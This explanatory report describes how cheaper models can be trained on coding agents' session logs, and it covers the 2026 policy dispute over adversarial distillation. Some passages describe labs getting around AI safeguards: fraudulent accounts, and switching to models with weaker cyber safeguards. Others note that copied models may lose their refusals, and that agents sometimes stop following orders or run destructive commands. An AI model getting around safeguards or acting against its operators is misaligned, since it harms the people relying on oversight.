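# Training Cheaper AI Models on the Recorded Actions of Stronger Agents

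## What an agent's session log contains and how a model learns from it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex help programmers by editing files, running commands and searching the web. The model itself only produces text, so a program called the harness gives it the task, runs the tool calls it writes and returns the results. Claude Code and Codex also save a record of each run on the user's machine, in a file called the session log. The log contains the run's trajectory: the task, any visible reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the final answer, in order.

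Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies do it because small models cost less to run than strong ones. Distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner, usually against the terms of use, is called adversarial distillation. Session logs matter because they give anyone who pays for a strong agent a written record of how it works. How well that record can substitute for the agent depends on what the log contains and what a training method can do with it.

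### One task, line by line

Suppose a programmer has a small Python project with a failing test and asks the agent to fix the leap-year function. The run might go like this.

| Step | Action | Observation (what the tool returns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the test suite | One failure: `days_in_year(1900)` gave 366, the test expects 365 |
| 2 | Open the file that defines the function | The file's text, with the line `return 366 if year % 4 == 0 else 365` |
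| 3 | Replace that line with one that treats century years as leap years only if 400 divides them | Confirmation of the edit |
| 4 | Run the test suite again | All 12 tests pass |
| 5 | Final answer: a short explanation of the bug and the fix | None |

On disk this looks less tidy. Claude Code writes its logs as JSON lines, a text format in which each line is a self-contained record made of named fields. The tool call in step 1 would contain something close to this:

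```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "name": "Bash", "input": {"command": "pytest"}}
```

The harness runs the command and writes the result on a later line under the same identifier, so a program reading the file can match the two. As Pearce explains in *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line*, the result is, confusingly, inside a message from the user. Anthropic's interface has only two roles, user and assistant, and the model cannot issue its own tool results, so the harness supplies them as the user. One message from the model can also hold several blocks, such as a sentence saying it will read a file, followed by the call that reads it.

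The harness also logs timestamps, token counts, the working directory, a structured version of each edit, and copies of files from before the agent changed them, which the undo function uses. Much of this never reaches the model. Pearce points out that the extra data on a tool's run is stored outside the message, and only the message goes back to the model. Anyone turning logs into training examples therefore has to separate the model's input and output text from everything else.

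That is mostly routine work, but two features of the logs can cause mistakes. When the agent hands part of a job to a subagent, the subagent's steps go into a separate file. When a conversation grows long, a user can compact it, which replaces the earlier history in the model's working context with an AI-written summary. The original messages stay in the file, as Pearce notes in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, so the log then includes messages that were no longer in the model's context when it chose its next action.

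The table above has no column for reasoning. Between steps 2 and 3, the model had to work out why 1900 is not a leap year. It may also have considered whether the test itself was wrong, or whether to use Python's built-in calendar functions instead. A log without reasoning shows the edit but not the alternatives the model rejected.

### What Claude Code and Codex keep on disk

Claude Code creates one file per session in a folder under the user's home directory. Anthropic says that anything that passes through a tool is saved there, including file contents, command output and pasted text, so if a command prints a password, the log will contain it. The files are unencrypted plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions.

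Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default. The user can choose any limit from one day upward, or turn logging off. But sessions that the user started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork, two other Anthropic products, ordinarily have no age limit until the user sets one. Claude Code also stops deleting files whenever it cannot safely work out which limit applies.

Users who value their logs tend to keep them longer. Willison (2025), a software developer, had 379 MB of logs in October 2025. He complained about the default deletion of logs after 30 days and published a setting that postpones it for 274 years. Pearce found that 45% of 556 session files on one machine were older than the default limit, and could not say why. However, Pearce also reports having set the limit to ten years. That may fully explain the old files, so the figure is weak evidence that the default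 deletion fails.

Codex also stores transcripts locally, so that a user can reopen an earlier run with its history, plan and approvals intact, as OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes. Saving is on by default. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes one setting that turns it off and another that caps the size of the history file by dropping the oldest entries. Aident's *Codex Session JSONL Filling Your Disk?* (2026), a software vendor's guide tested in July 2026, reports that archiving a session only moves its file to another folder, where it stays until the user deletes it.

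The provider may also keep a copy. According to OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, deleting a chat immediately removes it from the user's history and schedules it for deletion from OpenAI's systems within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer for security, safety or legal reasons, or if the user has allowed training on it and OpenAI has already separated it from the account.

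Requests, tool calls, tool results and answers are readable in these files, but most of the reasoning is not. Current models write a reasoning trace for their own use before they act or answer, and providers withhold it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, current Claude models return an empty reasoning field, though the customer pays for the full trace in both cases.

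Anthropic's server does return a long string called a signature, which contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The harness must send it back unchanged with each tool result, because the server decrypts it to restore the model's earlier reasoning before the next step. So the full reasoning for the leap-year fix would be stored on the programmer's disk, but the programmer couldn't read it.

On 25 August 2026, jqit_suwa, a writer on the Japanese programming site Qiita, counted 5,419 reasoning blocks in their collection of 91 Claude Code logs. Every block had a signature and an empty text field. The signatures took up 19.6 MB of the logs' 315 MB, about 6%, or roughly 3.6 kB per block. The logs come from one person's machine, but the empty fields match the default that Anthropic documents. A user who had asked for summaries would find some text there.

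Some of the model's thinking does reach the log in readable form. Several recent Claude models write progress updates between tool calls, telling the person watching what they have just found and what they will do next. Developers who ask for these updates receive a summary of each, normally a sentence or two. In the leap-year run, such a note before step 3 might include the diagnosis that the function ignores the century rule, but not the reasoning that led to it.

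Codex logs follow the same pattern. *codex session file schema*, by lin-guanguo, shows that a reasoning entry has a readable summary, an empty content field and an encrypted string, while tool output is ordinary text. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens, but it offers summaries for models that support them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, links the clear-text content field to GPT-OSS, the company's models with downloadable weights. Encrypted reasoning from one provider can also be impossible to decrypt at another. In a note on a Codex code change, reproduced in *Commit graph*, the developer Bolin describes sessions that began with a ChatGPT login and failed to decrypt when the user resumed them with OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

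### Training a student on a trajectory

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that can already write and code, here called the student, and trains it further on chosen examples. For each token in an example, the training program adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability that the student gives to that token.

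For an agent, the example is a trajectory. Write $x$ for the task, and $r_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ for the reasoning, action and observation at step $t$:

$$\tau = \big(x, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_T, a_T, o_T)\big)$$

In the leap-year run $T = 5$. The action $a_1$ is the command that runs the tests, $o_1$ is the failure report, and $a_5$ is the final answer, with no observation after it. Everything before step $t$ forms the history,

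$$h_t = (x, r_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, r_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The training program then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the student finds the teacher's behaviour surprising:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\log p(r_t \mid h_t) + \log p(a_t \mid h_t, r_t)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the student's probability. Each logarithm is a sum over tokens. If an action has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the action has probability 0.36 and adds $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$ to the loss. If training raises these probabilities to 0.9, 0.98 and 0.95, the action adds only about 0.18.

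*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses this objective, except that it writes reasoning and action as one joint probability. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters and visible reasoning. It attempted 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems, once each, with search and code tools. Kang and colleagues discarded the trajectories that ended in a wrong answer and trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the rest, for two passes through the data on four A100 graphics processors. A similar filter works on coding logs that include the last test run, as the leap-year task's log does in step 4.

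The observations $o_t$ appear in the history, but the student is not trained to predict them. The training program lays out the trajectory as one long string of tokens and attaches a mask that marks reasoning and action tokens with 1 and observation tokens with 0. Only tokens marked 1 count towards the loss. The observations remain in the input, so the student still sees the failure report when it learns to open the file.

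The basic reason for this, given by Kang and colleagues, is that observations come from the environment and not from the model. When the student runs, a real test suite will produce the test results, so the student doesn't need to learn to write them. Opening a file takes one short command but can return hundreds of lines, so without a mask most of the training signal in step 2 would go into predicting the contents of source files. A student trained to continue its own commands with plausible output might also invent a passing test result instead of waiting for the harness to run the test.

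Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model*, go further and give reasoning and action separate masks, so that no token belongs to both. The loss then has separately weighted reasoning and action parts, although they set both weights to 1. For session logs, the split is useful mainly because it shows which part is missing.

If the log holds no reasoning, the loss shrinks to

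$$L_{\text{act}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid h'_t), \qquad h'_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Without the reasoning term, the student isn't trained to write out its thinking. The action term also changes. With the full trajectory, the student learned to produce the corrected line of code after reading an argument about century years. Now it must produce that line directly after the file's contents, and its history no longer includes the reasoning from earlier steps.

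It would be a mistake to conclude that the loss has become meaningless. With unlimited data and a large enough student, minimising $L_{\text{act}}$ leads to

$$p(a_t \mid h'_t) = \mathbb{E}_{r_{1:t} \mid h'_t}\big[p_T(a_t \mid h'_t, r_{1:t})\big],$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and the average runs over all the reasoning the teacher might have written on the way to this point. A perfect student would act exactly as often as the teacher does in each way, and never write a word of reasoning. Real students are small and see a limited number of trajectories. They have to do silently, within the computation for a few tokens, what the teacher did over hundreds or thousands of them. For the test command in step 1 that hardly matters. For a subtle bug it might matter a great deal, and no formula settles how much.

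A log with summaries falls in between. If a summary $s_t$ replaces $r_t$, the loss has both its terms again, but the student learns to write summaries in the style of the summarising model and to act based on those summaries, whereas the teacher acted based on the longer $r_t$.

### What a fixed log cannot supply

The classic form of distillation uses more than the teacher's text. At each position the training program compares the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the student's, and shrinks the gap. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

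$$\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{v} p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $p_S$ is the student's probability. Suppose that at the start of the leap-year task the teacher leaned 60% towards running the tests, 35% towards opening the file and 5% towards something else. Someone with access to those numbers can teach the student that opening the file was nearly as good. The log records only that the agent ran the tests.

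Liu and colleagues can train the student on the teacher's full probabilities because they can run their teachers, versions of GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA, themselves. Their method cannot be used on a log from Claude Code or Codex, which lacks those probabilities, but their masks can. On average, training on the recorded tokens moves the student towards the same target as training on the full probabilities. However, each token is a single sample from the teacher's distribution, and exactly the same history seldom recurs in long agent runs, so it takes far more text to teach the student as much.

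A log also shows only what the teacher did. If the student, working alone, edits the wrong function in step 3 and breaks two other tests, the log does not show how to recover, because the teacher never made that mistake. The student's history no longer resembles the ones it trained on, and each further error can increase the difference. Logs that contain the teacher's own errors and repairs help somewhat, but a weaker model makes different errors.

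The usual answer to this problem is on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task and the teacher scores what the student wrote. Many versions score each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it given the same history. Training then makes the student less likely to write tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, for instance by minimising $\text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)$ over the histories that the student itself reached. In a looser version, the teacher writes a better next step wherever the student went wrong. Both versions train the student on its actual mistakes, including the broken tests above. But both need a teacher that still responds to queries, and the token-by-token version also needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. Old session logs provide neither. A customer with access to the teacher could ask for corrections, but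 each attempt would require new queries, which the provider could see.

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The student tries a task many times, receives a reward for the result, such as 1 if all tests pass and 0 if not, and training makes the actions from rewarded runs more likely. In its simplest form the update follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla \log p(r_t, a_t \mid h_t)\Big],$$

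where $R(\tau)$ is the reward and $\nabla$ stands for the change in weights that raises the probability most quickly. The sum has the same ingredients as the loss for supervised fine-tuning, and again leaves out the observations. The difference is that the runs are the student's own, weighted by how they turned out, so the student can find solutions that no teacher showed it. It can also fail every time, receive no reward and learn nothing, which is one reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's trajectories. A session log can contribute the task, and sometimes a test that tells success from failure. It cannot say what would have happened had the student typed a different command. For that, someone has to rebuild the project as it stood before the agent began and run the command there. Claude Code's copies of edited files cover only part of that project, since they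 leave out whatever the agent changed through shell commands.

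## Three views of the risk and the questions that divide them

Nearly all of the public debate about training on a stronger agent's records concerns Chinese companies and American models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of harvesting Claude's outputs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and the US government repeated the accusation over the following months. A laboratory that collects an agent's tool calls through the provider's interface gets much the same material as a programmer's session log contains, so most, but not all, of the arguments also apply to logs.

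Some people want providers and governments to protect trajectories, because rivals can use them to copy expensive skills. Others think copying accounts for little of an agent's strength. A third group, which overlaps with the second, worries more about the protections than the copying.

### The case for protecting trajectories

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation lets a competitor acquire a capability in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing it. The original company had to work out which practice tasks teach an agent to debug, build them, and pay for the many runs in which the model failed. The competitor skips this work because it gets a record of a model that has already learned. According to Anthropic, the three campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, which it considers Claude's most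 distinctive capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the brief *Adversarial Distillation* on the same day. It lists agentic coding and tool use among the main targets, because copying from an agent can transfer "full-task solving behavior" as well as reasoning. In the leap-year example, that would mean copying the habit of running the tests before and after an edit, as well as the corrected line. The developer Andrew O'Shei reported in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) that OpenAI gave a security reason in November 2026 for hiding its models' reasoning more tightly. OpenAI said copied reasoning can pass on skills in areas such as offensive security.

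The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out the national-security view in *Adversarial Distillation* (2 June 2026). US companies spend heavily to protect their model weights from theft, but distillation bypasses those protections because it needs only the models' outputs. The gains also compound, because a student model that starts from good examples can solve more of the problems in its later reinforcement learning and so learn from harder ones. Once one Chinese developer has distilled a US model, others can copy that developer's model. Because American servers generate the training data, the developer doing the copying can use its own scarce chips for other work. Anthropic adds that if Chinese models improve quickly by copying, observers will wrongly conclude that export controls on chips have failed.

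Anthropic and US agencies described illicit distillation in harsher terms over the summer. In July, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called it "IP theft and industrial espionage", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA called it the "critical core" of the accused companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

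CNAS infers this largely from the companies' behaviour. It argues that they are competent firms in a highly competitive market, and that running such campaigns for nothing would be "a remarkable strategic error". CNAS also cites benchmark gains that the research group Epoch AI measured in public distilled models, the weakness of China's own industry for expert training data, and Chinese researchers' remarks about a reliance on shortcuts. The inference from behaviour is reasonable, but it shows only that the data is worth more to these firms than they pay for it. If access is cheap, that could be true even if the data isn't worth much.

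CNAS's argument from volume is weaker than it looks. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS divides this equally among the three laboratories and says each share exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model. A third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is only 8 to 21 times as much. The actual shares were also very unequal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens by Lambert's method, less than Epoch AI's figure for R1.

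CNAS acknowledges that the effect is hard to measure directly. Someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outside analyst has the necessary materials. Benchmark patterns don't help much either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, which may be because those skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese companies chose to spend their limited resources there.

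### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic's other main argument is about safety. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. If the copier then publishes the student model's weights, no government can control who gets the capability.

By September the claim was stronger. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's safeguards "do not transfer" to a copy. It also reports from Anthropic's own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over across domains. The report gives no figures for this research, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or which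 student models Anthropic tested.

Part of the claim follows almost directly from how Claude is protected. Some of that protection comes from classifiers, separate programs that check requests and block some of them. These run on the provider's side, so a student trained on transcripts does not acquire them. Claude itself also learned to refuse some requests, but a student learns from the examples it gets, and ordinary coding work rarely gives Claude a reason to refuse. A student would learn nothing from the leap-year log about turning down a request for malware. The Frontier Model Forum also expects students to gain strong coding ability with little or none of the source model's safety training.

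Experimental results are more mixed than "do not transfer" suggests. Penligent, a software vendor, reviews studies in which students gained a capability without adopting all of the teacher's behaviours. In other studies, students inherited hidden traits from numbers, code, reasoning traces and even agent trajectories generated by the teacher. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how the two models are related and on the training method. A refusal habit might therefore survive copying, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

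A laboratory that reached the same capability without copying would also lack Anthropic's safeguards. It would have whatever safeguards it chose to build, and a laboratory that copies can still add safety training afterwards. Distillation may change how soon a capable model exists outside the original provider's control. The safety argument therefore depends on how much copying speeds up a rival, which the sceptics dispute.

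On 23 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint test of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. They found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That counts against the idea that K3 had already acquired the most worrying skills, by copying or otherwise. However, the test did not measure how often K3 refused requests.

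The other is Anthropic's account of an attempt by Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable. Anthropic says that Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the attempt, and that Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. If this is right, a teacher model that refuses dangerous tasks also gives a lab copying it fewer demonstrations of them. This protection is partial if Anthropic is also right that general reasoning is enough to transfer dangerous skills.

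In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the legal commentator Bahrad Sokhansanj wants CAISI to investigate before Congress acts. Its researchers could test whether a distilled model keeps the safeguards of the original, and whether open-weight models, which anyone can download, already help an attacker as much as a distilled model would.

### The case that imitation is only a start

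Lambert replied to Anthropic one day after its accusation, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He conceded that Claude had become an unusually good teacher model for agentic behaviour, and that a laboratory with no training pipeline for a skill could gain a lot quickly by copying it. He also thought the number of tokens he had estimated, a figure CNAS later used, was substantial and could meaningfully improve a model. But he would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese laboratories had achieved.

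One reason is that a large set of good outputs is hard to use. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher unexpectedly makes the student worse, and explaining why is itself a research problem. The larger reason is reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes to generating the student's own attempts. A laboratory that has copied millions of trajectories still needs the chips and engineering to generate those attempts.

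A developer at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models, goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post of 12 June. The developer argues that distilled data mainly supplies a "cold start", an efficient way to get the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. But a student model can also reach those successes alone by making many attempts at each problem, training on the best ones and repeating. DeepSeek showed this when it trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model that had seen no such examples. The method worked, though it was less efficient and the result was slightly odd.

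The Zyphra developer argues that the usual obstacles for a laboratory are building varied training environments, checking results reliably, and keeping the student from earning the reward without doing the task. A transcript doesn't supply the environments, checks, or safeguards, but it may help someone build them. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct developers' working environments from transcripts, a step that reinforcement learning on a logged task requires.

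CNAS objects that the teacher can also take part in reinforcement learning, by grading the student's attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Kimi K3, Lambert doubts that this grading had a substantial effect, because the samples were few, model graders are unreliable, and using the strongest models as graders throughout training would cost too much. The dispute hardly matters for old session logs, because grading new attempts requires access to the teacher itself.

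Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He still considers it useful when a laboratory enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems, though even then the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. But he agrees with the providers about reasoning, and calls data without the reasoning tokens "very hard to train on".

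Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi's success owed much to talent, infrastructure and resources. The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects the loss of access to be a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories. Xu also thinks China would develop a training-data industry if companies needed one. This weakens CNAS's argument, which relies on the absence of such an industry today. The Zyphra developer agrees with Xu, and suspects that Chinese companies copy models mainly because hiring human experts is slow and expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, though a company that has caught up is better placed to overtake later.

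Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who has pressed the accusations, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Newer data has weakened one popular sceptical argument. Lambert and Sokhansanj both pointed to DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as a sign that its use of Claude was minor, and Sokhansanj added that DeepSeek's models were nonetheless among China's best. Anthropic has since counted more than 12 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July 2026, though this count doesn't measure how much DeepSeek gained from them.

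The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June, had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when Chen and Zhang wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

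The Chinese government has answered in their place. After the White House accused Moonshot of covert distillation in July (Quartz, 2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the charge lacked any evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones to be copies of them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. In September it called distillation a neutral technique commonly used worldwide (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

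The point about timing has some force. Lambert makes a narrower version of it, judging that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have been used to train Kimi K3. But this rules out only the newest teacher model, and a student model can still learn a lot from an earlier one.

### The case for the people who pay

O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning from the customer's point of view. Users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did during a long autonomous run. O'Shei admits that a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. Without it, a bad run goes on longer before anyone notices, and an operator may learn of a destructive command too late to stop it.

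Lambert is concerned about research and small companies. In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects on 4 May 2026, he calls distillation an industry standard and objects to the phrase "distillation attacks". He would describe what some Chinese laboratories do as jailbreaking or abuse, because the wrong is in getting around the provider's controls. The Allen Institute's own Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open ones. Under questioning in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk conceded that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

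Lambert warns that vague rules would make it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models. Academics and small companies depend on those models, and he thinks replacements would take more than six months to build and win users. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes an odd situation in which a Western company may lawfully train on the outputs of a Chinese open model that allegedly learned from Claude, but not on Claude's own outputs.

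Sokhansanj questions whether distillation is "theft". Copyright doesn't cover text that a model writes without enough human authorship. Patent law doesn't apply, because a distiller copies no patented method. Trade secret law is a poor fit too, since any account holder can see ordinary outputs. Distillation usually does breach the terms of use. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) likewise told a US Senate committee in April that the American companies had found "a contractual violation". Sokhansanj thinks the legal case is stronger against people who use false identities to regain access after a provider has cut them off, which may be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

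Sokhansanj allowed one exception to this argument, which was that trade-secret law might apply if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence they had. In September Anthropic reported that several laboratories had obtained it. The legal case for protecting reasoning is therefore stronger than it looked in July. The legal position of the tool calls and answers that a session log holds in plain text has not changed.

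Another complaint is about fairness. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's accusations beside the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. Sokhansanj makes the same point about the whole industry, arguing that the leading companies learned from everyone else's writing and that a new right to stop others learning from their models would concentrate power further. That is a good reason not to create such a right, but copying could still be unsafe.

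This camp's demands would also burden a provider in different ways. O'Shei wants to read the reasoning, which doesn't require permission to train on it. But a customer who can read a trace can also copy it, so a provider can't easily satisfy auditors without also giving distillers training data.

### Where they agree and where they part

Nobody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic says that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the Frontier Model Forum also accepts distillation from open models whose licences permit it. Nobody defends the use of stolen credentials either. Lambert wants providers to be able to keep their reasoning traces private, and both CNAS and Sokhansanj want antitrust guidance that would let companies warn each other about suspicious accounts.

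The hard case is an ordinary paying customer who keeps the logs and trains a small model on them for in-house use. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as distillation done for foreign adversaries, which excludes this customer. Providers' terms generally forbid using outputs to build competing products, but it is debatable whether an in-house model competes. Lambert notes that providers have seldom enforced these terms against small developers.

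How much such a customer, or a rival, could gain depends first on whether training on recorded actions is enough to produce a capable agent. Anthropic and CNAS's view of the risk depends on the recordings transferring a large part of the stronger agent's skill. Lambert and the Zyphra developer expect them only to bring a student model to the point where reinforcement learning can begin.

The risk also depends on how well a student model learns from recorded actions without the agent's reasoning. If it learns poorly, the logs on users' machines are much less of a threat than providers suggest, and hiding the reasoning gives real protection against copying. If it learns nearly as well from actions alone, hiding the reasoning gives little protection while keeping customers from seeing how the agent works.

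Supply and price also matter. CNAS's inference that the campaigns must be worthwhile is stronger if the data is expensive. And if training on open models' outputs now works as well as training on Claude's, as Lambert suspects it sometimes does, restricting access to Claude's trajectories would slow a determined copier only slightly.

Finally, a defence has to work without burdening honest users more than they will accept. Lambert thinks fully restricting distillation is nearly impossible while companies sell access to their best models. The Frontier Model Forum, which favours restrictions, acknowledges that every extraction method it describes also has benign uses, so a filter strict enough to stop copiers will sometimes block researchers and paying customers too.

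## Does imitating recorded actions produce a capable agent?

Training on a stronger agent's trajectories has improved the student in nearly every published experiment. The student usually still scores below its teacher, and the gap varies considerably by test. Most of these experiments used open teachers whose reasoning the researchers could read, so the trajectories contained more than a Claude Code or Codex log does. For someone who has only logs, these results are closer to a best case than a forecast.

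### Small students with simple tools

Kang and colleagues tested their student agents on eight sets of factual and mathematical questions, six of which differed from the training questions. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on the teacher's written step-by-step reasoning, without tools. The agent with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 21.9%, compared with 21.2% for the reasoning-trained model with 1.5 billion. The 1.5-billion agent averaged 30.5%, compared with 27.7% for the 3-billion reasoning-trained model, and the 3-billion agent averaged 36.6%, compared with 33.5% for the 7-billion one. These results are the basis for the paper's main claim that a small student with tools can match the next larger one without them.

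Those agent scores reflect two extra techniques. When generating the training data, Kang and colleagues started the teacher's first thought with the opening of a step-by-step solution, which gave better trajectories but can't be done to a log that already exists. At test time, the students also wrote eight candidate actions for each step, discarded those whose code crashed, and kept one whose output agreed with most of the others. A copier could add this second technique to any student, but it requires more computing. With neither technique, the agents averaged 19.2%, 28.0% and 33.6%, so the smallest scored below the next size up and the other two only matched theirs.

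The scores for plain imitation, without the extras, show how much the trajectories themselves contributed:

| Student's parameters | Average before training (%) | Average after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.8 | 19.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 7.9 | 28.0 |
| 3 billion | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| 7 billion | 36.5 | 39.9 |

The teacher averaged 46.0%. The 7-billion-parameter student closed about a third of the gap to it, and the 3-billion-parameter student about half. The smaller students gained more partly because, before training, they often wrote tool calls that the harness could not run. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 29.2% without tools, eight points higher than with them, so much of its improvement came from learning to use the tools at all.

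Liu and colleagues tested models on simulated household tasks, a simulated web shop and questions that require several searches. Their largest LLaMA teacher, with 13 billion parameters, completed 75.3% of the household tasks, and a student about half its size completed 68.0%. A GPT-2 teacher with 1.5 billion parameters completed 71.2%, its 760-million-parameter student 64.8%, and its 120-million-parameter student only 43.7%. Treating reasoning and action separately added about four points over ordinary token-by-token distillation, a smaller effect than that of student size. All these students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so students trained on logs alone would probably do somewhat worse.

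### Coding and terminal agents in 2026

Many coding studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. The agent edits the project, and tests check whether the edit works. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), an early project called SWE-Gym used fewer than 500 successful trajectories to raise a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 14 points. By April 2026, three later student models of the same size had scored 54.2%, 56.1% and 62.4%, according to a comparison in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026).

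In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA fine-tuned a larger student, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super, on about 430,000 trajectories, mostly from the open model GLM-5.2. It solved 72.9% of SWE-bench Verified, only slightly more than the 71.3% from a run with a third as much training text. Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark of long tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, the same increase in training nearly doubled the student's score, from 6.4% to 11.7%.

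NVIDIA kept its best trajectories for this fine-tuning and used over a million others in an earlier training stage, mixed with repositories, code changes and build logs. That stage raised the DeepSWE score to 15.7%. In a smaller Nemotron model, most of the benefit came from the trajectories: the extra stage raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 59.7% to 60.5% without them and to 63.5% with them.

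Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks in fields from system administration to biology. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories, and its score rose from 7.5% to 26.2%. Other groups did as well with far less. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) lists results for seven training sets, all with Qwen3-32B as the student and all in the same harness, Terminus 2:

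| Training set | Approximate number of examples | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Task | 3,200 | 31.8 |
| Terminal-World | 5,700 | 31.5 |
| CLI-Universe | 6,000 | 33.4 |
| SkillSynth | 10,700 | 29.6 |
| Terminal-Lego | 15,300 | 24.3 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | 100,000 | 26.2 |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 490,000 | 27.4 |

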